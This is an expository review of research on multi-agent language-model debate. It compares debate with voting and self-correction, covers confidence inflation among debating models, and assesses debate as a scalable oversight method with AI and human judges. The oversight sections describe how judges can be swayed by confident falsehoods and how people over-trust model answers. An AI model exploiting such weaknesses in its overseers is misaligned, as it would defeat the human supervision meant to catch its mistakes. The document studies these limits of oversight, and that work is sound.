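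Even if debate doesn't change individual beliefs on average, it can make the final vote less accurate. Agents that have read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. Debate can also look better than it is. If five independent agents, each right 60% of the time, all adopt the majority's answer, each is then right 68% of the time, but the group is no more accurate than an initial vote would have been. A fair test therefore compares debate with an initial vote rather than with a typical agent.

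### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting, using groups of five agents on seven sets of questions. With a small Qwen model, one agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a vote 76.9%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

The Qwen result depends heavily on one task. In arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other six tasks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. The Llama evidence is more consistent, since the vote beat every form of debate on five of the seven tasks. A larger Qwen model scored 94% on school mathematics with either method. The results are stronger evidence that debate adds little than that it does harm.

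The average accuracy of individual agents also stayed about level from round to round, as the theory predicts, although on one task it fell from 49% to 40%. Choi and colleagues then tried to protect right answers by letting any agent that agreed with the majority keep its answer. This raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the simple vote. Locking in every right answer as soon as it appeared raised the average to up to 84%, but this required the answer key.

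The theory applies most directly to copies of one model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) also tested mixed teams, using GPT-4o-mini and smaller models from Meta and Mistral. They formed ten groups of three, some mixed and some with three copies of one model, and compared each group's vote before the debate with its vote after two rounds.

| Type of question | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Range of changes |
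|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 points |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 points |
| School mathematics | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 points |

Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, but the difference between subjects fits the theory. An agent can check a mathematical solution line by line. One of the everyday questions, however, asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the choices include "wearing out" and "falling apart". No calculation could settle that, so an agent has little to go on except how convincing the other agents sound.

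Adding a stronger model did not reliably help. A group with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents did worse after debating on all three kinds of question. Its initial vote was much better than a lone Mistral agent's answers, but the group lost some of that advantage during the debate.

### Debate compared with a second look

Agents in a debate read each other's arguments, but they also get a chance to reconsider their own answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to separate these two effects. Teams of ten copies of a small model worked on hard questions for three rounds. In the debates, each agent read the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction runs, each agent saw only its own previous answer. All teams chose their final answer by vote.

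| Questions | Model | Right after debate | Right after self-correction | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Mathematics | Ministral | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Mathematics | Llama | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Science, logic and accounting | Qwen | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
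| Science, logic and accounting | Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Science, logic and accounting | Llama | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction. It was less accurate in every comparison, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Ministral did worst in mathematics, where its agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' answers.

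Some teams instead read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. In mathematics, this worked better for Qwen than reading about the problem at hand (63.2% compared with 58.8%). The test used 1,017 problems, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some general methods may have carried over from the unrelated problems, but the relevant arguments probably did little good.

Debate and self-correction differ less in price than in token count. For Qwen in mathematics, almost all the extra tokens in a debate were input tokens. Output was about 2,400 tokens per problem in a debate and 2,300 in self-correction. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, debate cost 1.9 times as much as self-correction, although it used 3.4 times as many tokens.

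The software may also have needlessly weakened the debates by cutting each peer's explanation to about 140 tokens and putting the most confident peer first. The cut could hide the step that made an argument sound, and the ordering could encourage agents to follow whoever seemed surest. All three models were small, and larger ones may judge arguments better.

### Results in favor of debate

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reported much larger gains on logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either), and the agents must work out everyone's role from what the characters claim. Three agents running on different models each proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers.

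The group solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before the debate and 69% after it. On the eight-character puzzles, its score rose from 3% to 36%. A supervising model such as GPT-5 settled ties, which may have raised the group's final score. But tie-breaking cannot explain why the agents' individual accuracy on the four-character puzzles also rose, from 35% to 77%.

The study did not compare debate with having agents go through the characters again on their own, and this rechecking could account for much of the gain. In the mathematics test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, one Qwen agent answering once was right 26% of the time, while a team that reconsidered without debate reached 61%. Still, these puzzles suit debate well, because an agent can test any proposed solution against every statement.

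A wrong majority was hard to overturn even when the answers could be checked. When most of the group had assigned a character the wrong role, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the correct role 34% of the time. In one team, a smaller version of the model did so only 4% of the time. Going through all the characters a second time made no significant difference.

Another approach is to debate only when the first answer looks doubtful. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent, the leader, first answers alone. The software accepts the answer if the probabilities the model gave to its words indicate little doubt. Otherwise, a second agent criticizes the answer and the leader revises it. If the revised answer still looks doubtful, another agent offers support, and the software can call an expert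 agent as a last step.

Yoa and colleagues designed this scheme to avoid the balanced exchanges that leave beliefs unchanged. They also drew on a more hopeful theory by T. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who proved that debate can beat a vote if at least one early response fits the truth better than it fits any rival idea. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems.

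| Method | Right answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Vote of seven agents | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Adaptive scheme | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote of five runs of the adaptive scheme | 88.0% | 5,400 |

The scheme solved four more problems out of 500 than the ordinary vote, a difference that could easily be chance, but it used about a fifth of the tokens. With roughly as many tokens as the ordinary vote, voting over five runs of the scheme gained eight problems. With GPT-4.1-mini, the leads over voting were also small, and the two methods tied on one test.

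The main risk is that the scheme would accept a confident mistake without calling a challenger. Among 2,000 answers from the two models, those with the highest confidence were wrong 14.5% of the time. The scheme is therefore a good way to save money on debate but a weak safeguard against overconfidence.

### Hostile words and unchanged positions

An obvious remedy for agents that agree too easily is to tell them to argue harder. Du and colleagues found that when instructions made agents more stubborn, the agents agreed more slowly but reached better final answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested the effect of tone on newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6.

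Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 political and social questions from an opinion survey. Before each reply, the agent received an automated instruction to seek common ground, be neutral, or stress-test the other agent's position. It then wrote its reply, reported how far it agreed with the other agent, and chose an answer to the question.

Under the friendly instruction, agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10–19% under the hostile one. A separate AI judge that saw neither the instructions nor these reports mostly agreed with the agents about how much disagreement their replies contained. Yet Qian found that each agent's first and last choices were the same in 92–97% of cases.

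When an agent in a two-agent debate reported strong agreement with its peer's mild criticism of its position, it then changed its choice 55–100% of the time. Such agreement was rare, so agents changed their choice in only about 5% of all turns in these debates.

These questions had no right answer, so keeping a position was not a mistake, and Qian did not measure accuracy. Agents may be more willing to change their minds about arithmetic than about politics. But the result is a reason for caution about treating debate transcripts as evidence of scrutiny. A circuit breaker that tripped when agents agreed too readily would mostly measure the tone of their instructions, and a hostile prompt would keep it from tripping even if no agent reconsidered anything.

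### Confidence during a debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that facing an opponent made overconfident agents even more sure of themselves. They had ten models argue for and against six policy proposals in 60 debates. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100% and average 50%.

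| Opponent | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with instructions that the chance of winning was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their chances of winning at 75% or more. Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

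The timing may explain part of the rise, because each model gave its estimate just after writing its latest speech and before seeing the opponent's. A sensible debater would still expect a good reply, particularly from a copy of itself. The models were also arguing assigned sides, so a model could be confident of winning without being confident that its side was right.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A system should therefore not break ties in favor of the most confident debater, or halt a process merely because a challenger says it is certain.

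### Leaving the decision to a judge

In all the procedures so far, the agents that argue also produce the group's answer. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed leaving the decision to a separate judge. Two copies of a powerful model argue for opposing answers, and the judge, who can be a person or a weaker model that people trust, chooses between them. They hoped that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone could still tell which argument stands up to criticism.

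This removes the pressure on the debaters to agree, but the method works only if true arguments tend to persuade the judge more than false ones. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested an AI judge by having one agent state the truth calmly and another present a falsehood with confidence and emotion. According to Wynn and colleagues, the judge often chose the falsehood, and with high confidence.

The early tests of debate before a judge were more encouraging. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But the adviser in these tests argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would have been right only 50% of the time.

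In open consultancy, an AI adviser argues for the answer it considers right, as a real adviser normally would. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is too, so debate has to beat that figure to be useful. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which any such method of oversight had beaten open consultancy.

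### Why hidden information matters

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker AI models as judges. According to Qian's summary, debate worked better than asking the judge directly when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. The results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information. Longer debates brought no significant benefit.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a customer may cancel an 80-page contract that only the debaters have read. One debater quotes a clause that allows cancellation. The other quotes a later clause that rules it out for customers who accepted a discount. Each debater has a reason to look for the passage that helps its side, so the judge receives both clauses and can compare them without reading the rest of the contract.

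Suppose, using invented figures, that the debater on the right side can quote a decisive passage 70% of the time, and the debater on the wrong side can find one that looks just as decisive 20% of the time. A judge who knows nothing about the document starts at 50% accuracy. In 56% of cases, only the right side has such a passage, and the judge chooses correctly. In another 38%, both sides or neither have one, so the judge guesses and is right half the time. Debate raises accuracy to 56% + 19% = 75%. A judge who had read the document and found the same passages would be right just as often without a debate.

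This also suggests that debate might help people supervise agents that work for hours. Such an agent produces a long log that its supervisor has not read, and a challenger can quote the line that contradicts the agent's report. The software would have to check that every quotation is genuine, since the judge would otherwise have to trust the debaters.

Debate helps a judge who lacks skill less than one who lacks information. A person with no medical training can read two arguments about an operation and still be unable to tell which is sound.

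### What human judges do with a model's answer

Recchia and colleagues also questioned an influential result about oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people who could chat with an AI model answered hard questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone. This suggested that people could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it, though the study did not involve a debate.

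In Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the conversations about exam questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than people who ended with a wrong one (4.5 compared with 5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent none. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

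The suggested strategy can still produce a good score without any scrutiny. If a model is right on 70% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 20% of them, spread evenly over the model's right and wrong answers, together they score 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 76%, more than either would score alone. But the advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, which is when people most need another way to find its mistakes.

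Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people could consult GPT-3.5, and half of them also read arguments that the model had written for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for people who read the arguments and 69% for those who didn't. Only the people who didn't read the arguments did significantly worse than the model, so the arguments may have helped a little, but they did not make people more accurate than the model alone. This was also a weak form of debate, because neither side could respond to the other.

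In the second experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The model was right 75% of the time. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. On average, people became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

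A judge who already knows the model's answer may treat a debate in the same way, noticing the arguments for that answer and overlooking the others. Recchia and colleagues consider a judge closer to ideal if the judge has no prior beliefs and doesn't know which side the model favors. A designer can easily hide the model's answer until the judge has decided, but it is harder to stop the judge from guessing it, especially if the judge knows how often the model has been right before.
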